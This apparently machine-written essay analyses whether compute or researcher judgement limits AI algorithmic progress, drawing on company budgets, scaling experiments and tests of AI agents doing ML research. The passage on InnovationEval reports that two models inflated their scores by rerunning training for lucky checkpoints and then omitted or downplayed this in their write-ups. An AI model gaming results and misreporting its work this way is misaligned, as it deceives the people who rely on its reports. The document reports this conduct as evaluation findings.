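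There is much less evidence on how widely taste varies among people. Forethought cites a survey in which forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers to imagine a company where everyone was as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The researchers' median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast. Tom Davidson uses this to argue that smarter researchers would get around a chip shortage better than a larger number of ordinary researchers would.

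The figure only weakly supports that argument. It comes from eight people's guesses about a company that nobody has observed. It also covers everything that makes someone a good researcher, including fast coding, so it does not isolate taste. Respondents may overrate the top employee, whose record partly reflects luck and a larger share of the chips. Measuring taste directly would require giving many researchers the same problems and comparing how much compute they used, but TasteVal had as few as two people on some problems and reports only the best of them.

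Some practitioners describe taste as closer to instinct than to reasoning. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on the open Tülu 3 language models writes that progress depends on exploring the data, building intuitions and launching "yolo runs", which are training runs started on a hunch. The Tülu 3 team found that a small dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning, which the researcher calls a lucky find.

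### What good judgement saves

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much compute a moderately good judge could save. Suppose that 2% of a laboratory's ideas work and that each test takes 100 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Testing ideas at random would then take 50 tests, or 5,000 GPU-hours, per success on average.

Now suppose its researchers screen the ideas first, and let through 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 20 are good and 980 are bad. The laboratory tests 12 good ideas and 196 bad ones, which takes 20,800 GPU-hours, or about 1,730 per success. With perfect foresight it would test only good ideas, which would take 100 GPU-hours per success.

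In general,

compute per success = c × (1 + (1 − h)/h × b/g)

where c is the compute for one test, h is the hit rate before screening, and g and b are the shares of good and bad ideas that pass. The quality of the screening enters only through the ratio b/g, here one third. The same screening saves less when more of the ideas are good to begin with:

| Hit rate before screening | No screening | With screening | Perfect foresight | Largest possible saving |
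|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1,730 | 100 | 50x |
| 10% | 1,000 GPU-hours | 400 | 100 | 10x |
| 30% | 333 GPU-hours | 178 | 100 | 3.3x |

The second and third rows are close to the hit rates in the two transformer studies, which were 11% under the strict test and 29%. Those studies tested ideas that had already looked good enough to publish. A laboratory's untested ideas probably fail more often, so good judgement about which ones to test could save more.

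Given one good idea and one bad one, the imaginary researchers would pick the good one 70% of the time, if they tossed a coin whenever both passed or both failed. That is between the 64% that Jiaxin Wen's trained model scored on the hard pairs and the 77% it scored overall. The human experts in that study did no better than chance. Judges like them would let through good and bad ideas equally often, so their screening would save nothing.

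Screening throws away 40% of the good ideas, so the laboratory needs 83 ideas for each success instead of 50. This hardly matters if AI systems can produce ideas easily, but it matters a lot if good ideas are scarce. Judging ideas also takes compute when AI systems do it, so in this example screening saves compute only if judging an idea takes less than about 39 GPU-hours.

Even perfect judges cannot bring the compute per success below 100 GPU-hours, because the laboratory still has to test the idea that works. They can reduce it by at most a factor of one divided by the hit rate. After that, the laboratory can get more from the same chips only by finding ideas with larger gains or by using less compute per test.

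## What experiments cost and whether small ones are enough

How much compute a test takes depends on whether a small run can stand in for a large one. If it can, a fixed stock of chips supports many experiments. If most ideas need a run close in size to the finished model, even a rich company can test only a few each year.

### What companies spend

AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff. Epoch AI compiled the costs of three of them from the public accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from press reports of Anthropic's projections for 2025.

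| Cost ($ million) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |

MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on its whole staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. The staff figures include salespeople and managers, so the gap between compute spending and researchers' pay is even wider. Anthropic's ratio is at least 1.4, though Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative.

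Spending has since grown rapidly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the third quarter alone cost nearly $10 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

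These totals combine research with serving customers. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. That is more than the company's total compute spending in the same months, so staff and other costs presumably make up a good part of R&D spending. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $17 billion, of which compute was 53%, compared with 70% in the 2025 projections. The two sets of accounts may treat share awards differently, but staff costs are clearly still not negligible.

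The final training run uses a small share of research compute at every company with usable data. The share is roughly a tenth at OpenAI, and Denain and Wu put it at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since these companies can copy what already works. Only MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, and it falls to about 12% without one video model whose training cost is very uncertain.

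One would expect heavy spending before the final training run if researchers often can't tell in advance what will work. But this spending also covers synthetic data and unreleased models, and no outsider knows how much of it goes to testing ideas.

### One to three, or nine to one

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead assume that a company uses one unit of compute for research for every three it uses for training, citing a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final runs, the ratio of everything else to final runs was about nine to one, 27 times the ratio they assume. Cheryl Wu co-wrote both pieces.

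The two ratios divide the same budget differently. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for "training" compute and $1 billion for "research" compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost that the company spread over several years. These two amounts are probably the source of the 1:3 ratio. Epoch AI assumed that the research cost was spread over two years, for a total of $2 billion, and added it to the $3 billion because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. It then estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5 it used the number of chips and the length of the run, and for the other models it converted estimates of their training FLOP into dollars.

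That separate estimate came to about $500 million, a sixth of the spending that OpenAI labelled as training. Most of the training budget must therefore have gone to test runs, unreleased models and similar work. This would hold even if the estimate were much too low. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model of the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time), running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still only a quarter of the $5 billion total.

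Nine to one is too high as a ratio of experiments to final runs, because the nine includes spending on synthetic data and unreleased models. If experiments were only a third of the spending outside final runs, the ratio would be three to one. These ratios are in dollars, and the ratio of calculations is lower still, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs and after failures. Even after both adjustments, it is hard to get anywhere near one to three.

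Whitfill and Wu add up the FLOP of each company's released models and divide by three. That ratio comes from the accounts, where "training" covers much more than released models. They describe this as their coarsest variable. An error of the same size every year would not change their estimate of how well labour replaces compute, but a drifting ratio could badly distort it. The ratio has changed at least once since their data end. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

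### What published innovations used

Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop each of the 36 innovations in his catalogue, which company budgets don't show. He chose techniques that the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors had built into their models, whether or not the papers behind them were famous. For each one, he added up the training compute of every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some figures came from the papers' authors.

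About half of the 36 would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

The dates in his table cast doubt on this. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight of the ten innovations published before 2020 used less than that, as did thirteen of the eighteen from 2020 to 2023. None of the eight from 2024 did, and seven of those used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's own work on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, was a near-frontier experiment by most definitions. It took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5% of the compute in DeepSeek-V3's final run.

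Barnett fitted a line and found the same trend. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, compute per innovation grew 2.5x a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the rise. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and around a thousand H100s.

However, the growth in compute used for experiments is weak evidence that researchers need more of it. Researchers who have more chips run larger experiments, and Barnett expects that in a shortage they would run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones sooner. Several of the 2024 entries are also large tests of existing ideas. For example, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to confirm the benefits of training a model to fill gaps in a text (fill-in-the-middle training), which another team had introduced two years earlier.

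His count also treats every innovation as equally valuable, although the transformer was worth far more than any other entry. It took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop and, on the revised estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, was worth a factor of about 350 by 2023. The catalogue covers only the main phase of training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning. It also leaves out innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed for their closed models and did not publish.

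*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Jack Sanderson and colleagues, sorts advances by the model sizes at which they help, not by what it took to develop them. Compute-independent advances help at every model size, while compute-dependent ones help mainly at large sizes. In the team's tests on small GPT-style models, combining compute-independent advances reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5.

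The compute-dependent advances did less harm as models grew, but the team's largest models were still too small to show a clear gain from them. The experiments therefore support the existence of such advances but don't show how much they help. The transformer is one of them, judging by its growing lead over the LSTM. So although it took little compute to invent, nobody could have measured most of its benefit with the compute its inventors used.

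### Forecasting a large run

Before training a full-sized model, researchers normally train a series of smaller models of increasing size with the same recipe, fit a scaling law to their errors, and extend the curve. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, though the report adds that some abilities remained hard to predict.

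Meta used the same approach to choose the size of Llama 3. It trained models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four thousand times the largest budget. The extrapolation gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. By Barnett's estimate, these experiments took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.2% of the final run. Two years earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues had used about 10²³ FLOP for their scaling experiments, nearly a fifth of what Chinchilla took to train.

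Forecasting how one recipe will do is easier than deciding between two. The second task needs a series of runs for each recipe, and the difference between them may be tiny compared with the effect of scale. A made-up case shows how quickly small errors grow. Suppose a laboratory measures an idea's compute multiplier at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, and each measurement may be off by 5%. It extends the trend to 10²⁵ FLOP:

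m(10²⁵) = m(10²¹) × (m(10²¹) / m(10¹⁹))²

The square appears because the forecast covers four powers of ten and the measurements only two. If the first measurement is 5% too low and the second 5% too high, the forecast is 28% too high. Most multipliers that companies find are around 1.2x, so the laboratory can't tell a typical improvement from a useless one when it extrapolates that far. It can repeat the small runs to reduce the error, or pay for a run at 10²³ FLOP to shorten the extrapolation.

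### Ideas that change places

Random error is the easier problem, since repetition reduces it. Some ideas really do become better or worse as models grow. Suppose that one idea has a multiplier of 1.5x at 10¹⁹ FLOP and loses a tenth of it with each tenfold increase in compute, while another starts at 0.8x and gains a tenth each time:

| Training compute | Fading idea | Growing idea |
|---|---|---|
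| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.50x | 0.80x |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.22x | 0.97x |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.98x | 1.17x |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.80x | 1.42x |

A laboratory that tests only at the smallest size will adopt the idea that ends up wasting 20% of its compute and drop the one that would have saved 30%. If it also tests at a second, larger size, it can see both trends and choose correctly, as long as the trends continue.

Alex Paino was describing innovations whose benefits fade with scale when he said of GPT-4.5 that many "look good at small scale" and then disappoint. GPT-4.5 was one of the largest training runs anyone had attempted, and his team had done large derisking runs beforehand to catch such failures. The fading has been measured in optimisers, whose lead over AdamW shrank from as much as 1.4x to about 1.1x. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where changes to the algorithm can alter the slope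 of the training curve, according to work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) cited by Epoch AI.

For some improvements whose benefits grow with scale, small experiments show no trend to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs occasional successes to learn from, so a series of tests of small models on hard problems would show no gain at all. A researcher who understands this won't conclude that the method is useless.

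Such ideas don't always need a new large run either. Researchers can apply reinforcement learning to a model the company has already trained, and one expensive base model can serve hundreds of experiments. Each test of a new architecture, however, requires training a model from scratch.

### Have large experiments become scarcer?

Tom Davidson, in his note for Forethought, uses history to argue that progress doesn't depend on near-frontier experiments. He starts from the observation that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments at a fixed level of capability. A sceptic would answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Whitfill and Wu put this into a formula:

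E = x × (research compute / training compute)

E is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and x is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be while researchers still learn what they need from it. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. A better algorithm makes both kinds of compute more productive by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. With the 1:3 ratio and no ability to extrapolate from smaller tests, a company could run a third of one experiment. With OpenAI's 9:1 ratio it could run nine, or 9,000 if x is 1,000. So x matters much more than the disagreement over the ratio.

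Davidson gives two replies to the sceptic. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute, which amounts to raising x. Second, he writes that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it didn't.

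He gives no growth rates, but rough ones support his premise. Training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, or 4.6x a year. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If supply had grown at that rate from 2014 to 2023, the number of frontier-sized runs it could support would have fallen about 260-fold.

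The world's supply is a poor measure of what the leading companies had available, though. In 2014 hardly anyone used a large share of the world's chips for AI research, and a few companies have since bought a growing share of them. OpenAI's compute grew about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI finds that both OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. The relevant ratio for a company is its experiment compute divided by the size of its largest run, but there are no public figures for this over the decade. The ratio almost certainly rose at OpenAI in 2025, since the research budget nearly doubled and the flagship's final run shrank.

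The claim that progress didn't slow is the weaker half of the argument. Anson Ho's range for the current rate runs from 2x to 50x a year, so progress could have halved without anyone being able to tell. Growing training compute would also have hidden a slowdown, because part of the measured gain came from the transformer's increasing advantage at scale, which would have continued even if researchers had found nothing new. Companies also hired many more researchers over the same years and gave them more experiment compute in total. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth of this kind still accounts for much of a leading company's speed.

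Davidson's history counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck. If progress required a fixed number of full-sized experiments, a fall in their number of anywhere near 260-fold would obviously have slowed it. Researchers evidently found ways to learn from relatively smaller runs. It is unclear whether a thousand times more thinking could reduce the necessary size much further, because the methods that made small runs informative, above all scaling laws, came from large programmes of experiments.

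### What researchers say holds them back

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that past breakthroughs took little compute. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, used two graphics chips. He said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips of the time, which he compared to about two of today's.

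Barnett's figures support Sutskever. The transformer's inventors trained each model on eight chips with a combined speed of 85 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Sutskever added that even OpenAI's first reasoning model did not need especially large amounts of compute. He agreed that a company trying to build the best system benefits from much more compute. He also recalled that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked computers large enough to show that those ideas worked.

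Sutskever has a reason to hold this view, since his company has far fewer chips than its rivals. He argued that the gap is smaller than it looks because the larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2025 alone was three times the $3 billion his company had raised. His examples are also all successes chosen after the fact, and they leave out the failed experiments of other teams looking for something equally good.

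Researchers in an earlier set of interviews put more weight on engineering. David Owen of Epoch AI asked eight researchers in 2024 about automating their work. They disagreed about how soon AI could plan research, but largely agreed that it would mainly take over coding and debugging in the near term. This suggests that labour limited how fast they could run experiments, at least before coding agents became good. However, the sample was small, and Owen asked mainly about automation, not about what the researchers would do with more chips.

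Paino and Sutskever disagree less than they seem to, because they were describing different stages of research. Sutskever was talking about how people first showed that an idea had promise, and Paino about what it takes to put dozens of changes into a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, where one bad change can spoil the training run. A company that can do a lot of thinking but has few chips might therefore keep producing promising ideas at a good rate but fall behind in finding out which of them to trust.

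### Waiting for a run to finish

Researchers who complain about compute may mean that they have too few chips or that their runs take too long. The difference matters for AI systems that think much faster than people, because a shortage of chips limits how many experiments they can run, while long runs make them wait for results before they can act on them.

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for twelve large experiments a year. It can run them one at a time, giving each the whole cluster for a month, or run all twelve at once for a year, giving each a twelfth of the chips. Both plans use the same amount of compute, but only the first lets researchers use each result to plan the next experiment. That makes the first plan better, but it works only if the training program can spread one run over the whole cluster without losing much efficiency.

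Barnett separates total calculation from hardware for a similar reason. Eight H100s working at 40% of their peak speed could repeat all the transformer paper's training in under four hours. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling experiments would take the same eight chips about a year. A cap on hardware alone would thus have allowed both. By contrast, testing a method for dividing one model among thousands of chips takes only a few training steps and almost no total calculation, but it can require a lot of hardware. One such method in Barnett's catalogue needed the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, and running fewer chips for longer would not have been a substitute.

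Even with plenty of chips, researchers would still have to wait for the largest runs to finish. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run lasted three to five and a half months. A team that needed the result of one such run before designing the next would get two to four attempts a year, however quickly it thought in between. Faster thinkers would gain most from experiments that finish in hours, so they would have a strong reason to find out how much they can learn about a large model from a small one.

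## What AI systems doing machine-learning research show

Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research usually record every proposal and every run, including the failures. One can use these logs to estimate how much of a gain came from good proposals and how much from running many tests.

### Language models in place of random changes

The search that found Lion changed programs at random. Newer systems use a language model to write the changes. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically supplies.

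DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the code that trains its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made one part of the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. As with FlashAttention, the new code does the same calculation as the old, so the evaluator could time it and check its output without training a model for each candidate. DeepMind says AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals for a problem, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system with a weaker language model, needed millions.

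Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, applies a similar loop to model training. According to VentureBeat, an AI agent reads a training program, changes something such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and trains a small model for about five minutes. If the model predicts unseen text better than before, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to train a larger model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, though Fortune (2026) notes that this model was still fairly small.

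About 3% of the tests succeeded, and the average success made training only 0.6% faster. At that rate, it would take about 32 successes, or 1,100 tests, to match a single 1.2x multiplier. The agent judged each change by one short run, so it probably kept some that seemed to help only by chance. But the gain on the larger model shows that many of the changes were real improvements.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (July 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searched for new kinds of linear attention, a form of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Language models proposed the designs, wrote the code and analysed the results. The system selected designs by their test scores and a language model's assessment. It ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the paper reports 106 state-of-the-art designs. The research team found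 that the number of successes rose steadily with compute and called this a scaling law for scientific discovery.

The result supports a much weaker claim, because any search with a constant hit rate, here 6%, finds twice as many successes when it runs twice as many tests, even if it picks its candidates at random. The count doesn't show that later designs were better than earlier ones, and the gains from the 106 alternative designs can't be added together, because a model normally uses only one of them. The search also used very small models, so many of the designs may not help larger ones.

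### Agents on the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it 1.6 times faster.

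An agent that could only find, adapt and tune existing ideas might therefore have made most of these gains. However, many of the early records came from catching up with published research, which can happen only once. A third of the later records used invented ideas. One invention, the optimiser Muon, has also proved valuable far beyond the contest, as developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

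Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but they looked much like recent human records. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The public history doesn't show how many failed attempts came before each record or how closely people directed the agents.

One version of the nanogpt speedrun contest allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings, and the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes letting two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work on this version for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took 14,000 GPU-hours, and set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result.

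The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they depended on people's ideas. Claude, for instance, took a key part of its best recipe from code that a human contributor had posted. In one stage of the project, the team required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the starting point. Staff also intervened about 100 times, sometimes only to check on progress and sometimes to restart an agent or move it off a method it had spent too long on.

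By August, newer models could get much further without seeing other people's entries. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company made 153 runs with 18 models, with no access to the internet. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the latest human entry claimed 2,600. These are some of the best runs:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Share of the gap to the human entry closed |
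|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5's run lasted almost nine days on eight chips, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. Even so, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. All the winning ingredients resembled published techniques, which the models may have learned about in training.

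In July METR (2026) compared the cost of progress by agents and by people. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that improving the speedrun record by 1% takes a person about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March. The agents made more progress per dollar than people only for the first $0 to $3,000 of spending. The estimate is rough, and it counts people's labour but not the chips they used.

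METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them, so running the same agent for twice as long does not double the gain. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and used them wastefully. The runs with the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR retested the final programs. All the models METR names are older than Fable 5, which did far better than GPT-5.5 in Prime Intellect's test.

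### Judgement inside the loop

With a hit rate of 3%, autoresearch looks like trial and error with unusually fast programming. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for that description from 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on problems from mathematics and programming contests. The most common kind of change was to adjust a number in the program. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score but less common. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the language model added were ones the search had already deleted.

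The team also took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned the numbers in them with a standard method, using only 24 tries per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. On these problems, a much simpler method could have replaced most of the later search. This may not hold for model training, where one try can take hours.

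The differences between models in the August speedrun are hard to explain if the agents were only trying things at random. After 24 hours on identical hardware, Fable 5 was 224 steps ahead of GPT-5.5, while two runs with the same model typically differed by about 54. Prime Intellect also compared the models after equal numbers of experiments and reports that the ranking barely changed, so Fable 5 must have made more progress per experiment.

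Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the weaker ones were worse at testing them. They would reject a whole family of methods after a single run, or treat a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5, for example, retried an old setting under a new recipe and set a record.

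This kind of judgement is improving quickly. TasteVal measures how much experiment compute a model needs to match a human expert. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency on it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Improvement in the best models' final scores has not sped up in the same way, which suggests that newer models mostly need fewer experiments to reach good results, rather than reaching much better ones.

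Even with good judgement, an AI system still needs experiments to settle many questions. The Muon optimizer adjusts each update to a network so that the update's different directions have about equal strength, using an approximate formula for speed. Kimi K3 simulated the formula and found that the strengths, which should all equal 1, ranged from 0.68 to 1.13. It then found coefficients that narrowed the range to between 0.999 and 1.001. But when it trained a model with them, the error was slightly higher than before (3.289 against 3.287), so the more exact formula did not help the network learn.

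The loops therefore mix reasoning with trial and error. Because a language model's proposals draw on thousands of published experiments, far fewer are wasted than in a blind search like the Lion team's test of random programs. But the agents still need 35 tests for each small success, so they can't predict their results well.

### Inventing a method

The speedruns mostly reward small changes to a known recipe. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can discover a new method. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new way to improve an already trained language model. The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

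On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting point. But it made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved only 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory that used these agents would have to check everything they reported, which takes labour and more compute.

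Epoch AI also tested models with prior knowledge of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data seems to have included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments failed. In a separate test, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper and also failed to match the original method's score.

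If the models had lacked only the idea, giving them the paper should have solved the problem. Some of the shortfall must therefore come from carrying out the idea, including coding, tuning and reading the results correctly. Like the weaker models in the speedrun, Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works. The paper may also have left out details that its authors knew. These results don't show that ideas are easy to find, since neither model without the paper came up with anything comparable to SDPO.

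The 15% figure comes from a single target, which Epoch AI chose from among ideas that had succeeded. Many human teams were presumably looking for better training methods at the same time, and most probably found less than the SDPO team did. Epoch AI did not report how a human team would have done with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Developers have released newer models since the test, but the SDPO paper is probably in their training data, so a fair test would need a new target.

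Broader studies support the same conclusion. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave AI systems the background to 152 prominent conference papers. The systems often did not make the same key decisions as the papers' authors. The study measured similarity, not quality, so some of the systems' choices may have been just as good.

Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton University gave an AI system the research questions from two papers and asked the papers' authors to judge its work. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* news story, reports that the system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on bugs, but the authors gave it only two points out of six on one question and one out of six on the other. It settled on a hypothesis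 too early and did not go back when its method failed.

The same model did much better when it had a clear score to improve and a quick way to test its ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in a model. Each test took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the AI the researchers' ideas as a starting point made no difference. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could have achieved in a normal project.

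### Giving the agents more chips

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, argue that compute is not the bottleneck for today's agents. In their test, ResearchArena, three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. When reviewers looked only at the text, they rated the best agent's papers about as highly as the average submission to a leading conference. The scores fell when the reviewers could also check the code and results, and the team judged none of the papers good enough for such a conference.

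The papers' main weakness was their experiments. About half of the papers had too few, for example testing on only one small dataset. Of the papers by one agent, Kimi Code, 77% did not match the underlying code or results.

To test whether the agents needed better hardware, the team reran the eight machine-learning topics on much faster chips with Codex, an agent based on GPT-5.4. Codex's average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of ten. Zhang and colleagues concluded that poor experiment design, not a lack of compute, was holding it back.

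That is a reasonable conclusion about Codex, but the team did not repeat the test with the other two agents. The paper also mentions one new chip in one place and eight in another, so the size of the upgrade is unclear. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, and an agent that plans so few has little use for a faster chip. Kapoor's team also found that their system left much of its time and computing credit unused.

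Fable 5 made much better use of extra computing time. In the August speedrun, it closed 41% of the gap to the human entry after one day and 82% after almost nine days. An agent that designs experiments badly will seem to have enough compute, but a shortage of chips may start to hold it back as its judgement improves.

### Why mathematics went faster

AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026, including famous ones, whereas the agents in the machine-learning tests mostly recombined known methods. The resources needed to check an answer may explain part of the difference. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared the two fields directly.

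A mathematician or a computer program can check a proof without training a model, so an AI system can try many lines of argument and discard the failures with little compute. Testing a new training method takes at least one training run, often several to rule out a lucky random start, and then more at larger sizes to check that the method still works. A correct proof needs none of these runs because it holds regardless of the random start or the scale.

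Other explanations are possible. Mathematics has a long list of precisely stated open problems, while a machine-learning researcher often has to decide what the problem is. Developers also train their models heavily on mathematics because its answers are easy to mark, so the models may be better at it. Even in mathematics, automatic checking does not remove the need for human judgement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to state their goals and constraints so that the search would produce valid solutions.

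If cheap checking matters this much, AI should speed up some parts of machine learning much sooner than others. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving came from code that a computer could check and time in moments. METR expects that some other work can also be checked quickly, such as making finished models cheaper to run. But it warns that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to learn how well a new way of training the largest models works.

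## How researchers' thinking and computing power combine

If a company had far more thinking but no more chips, how much faster its software improved would depend on how well the extra thinking made up for experiments it couldn't run. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula for calculating output from the amounts of each input. Here the inputs are cognitive labour and experiment compute, and the output is the speed of software progress.

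### One number for substitution

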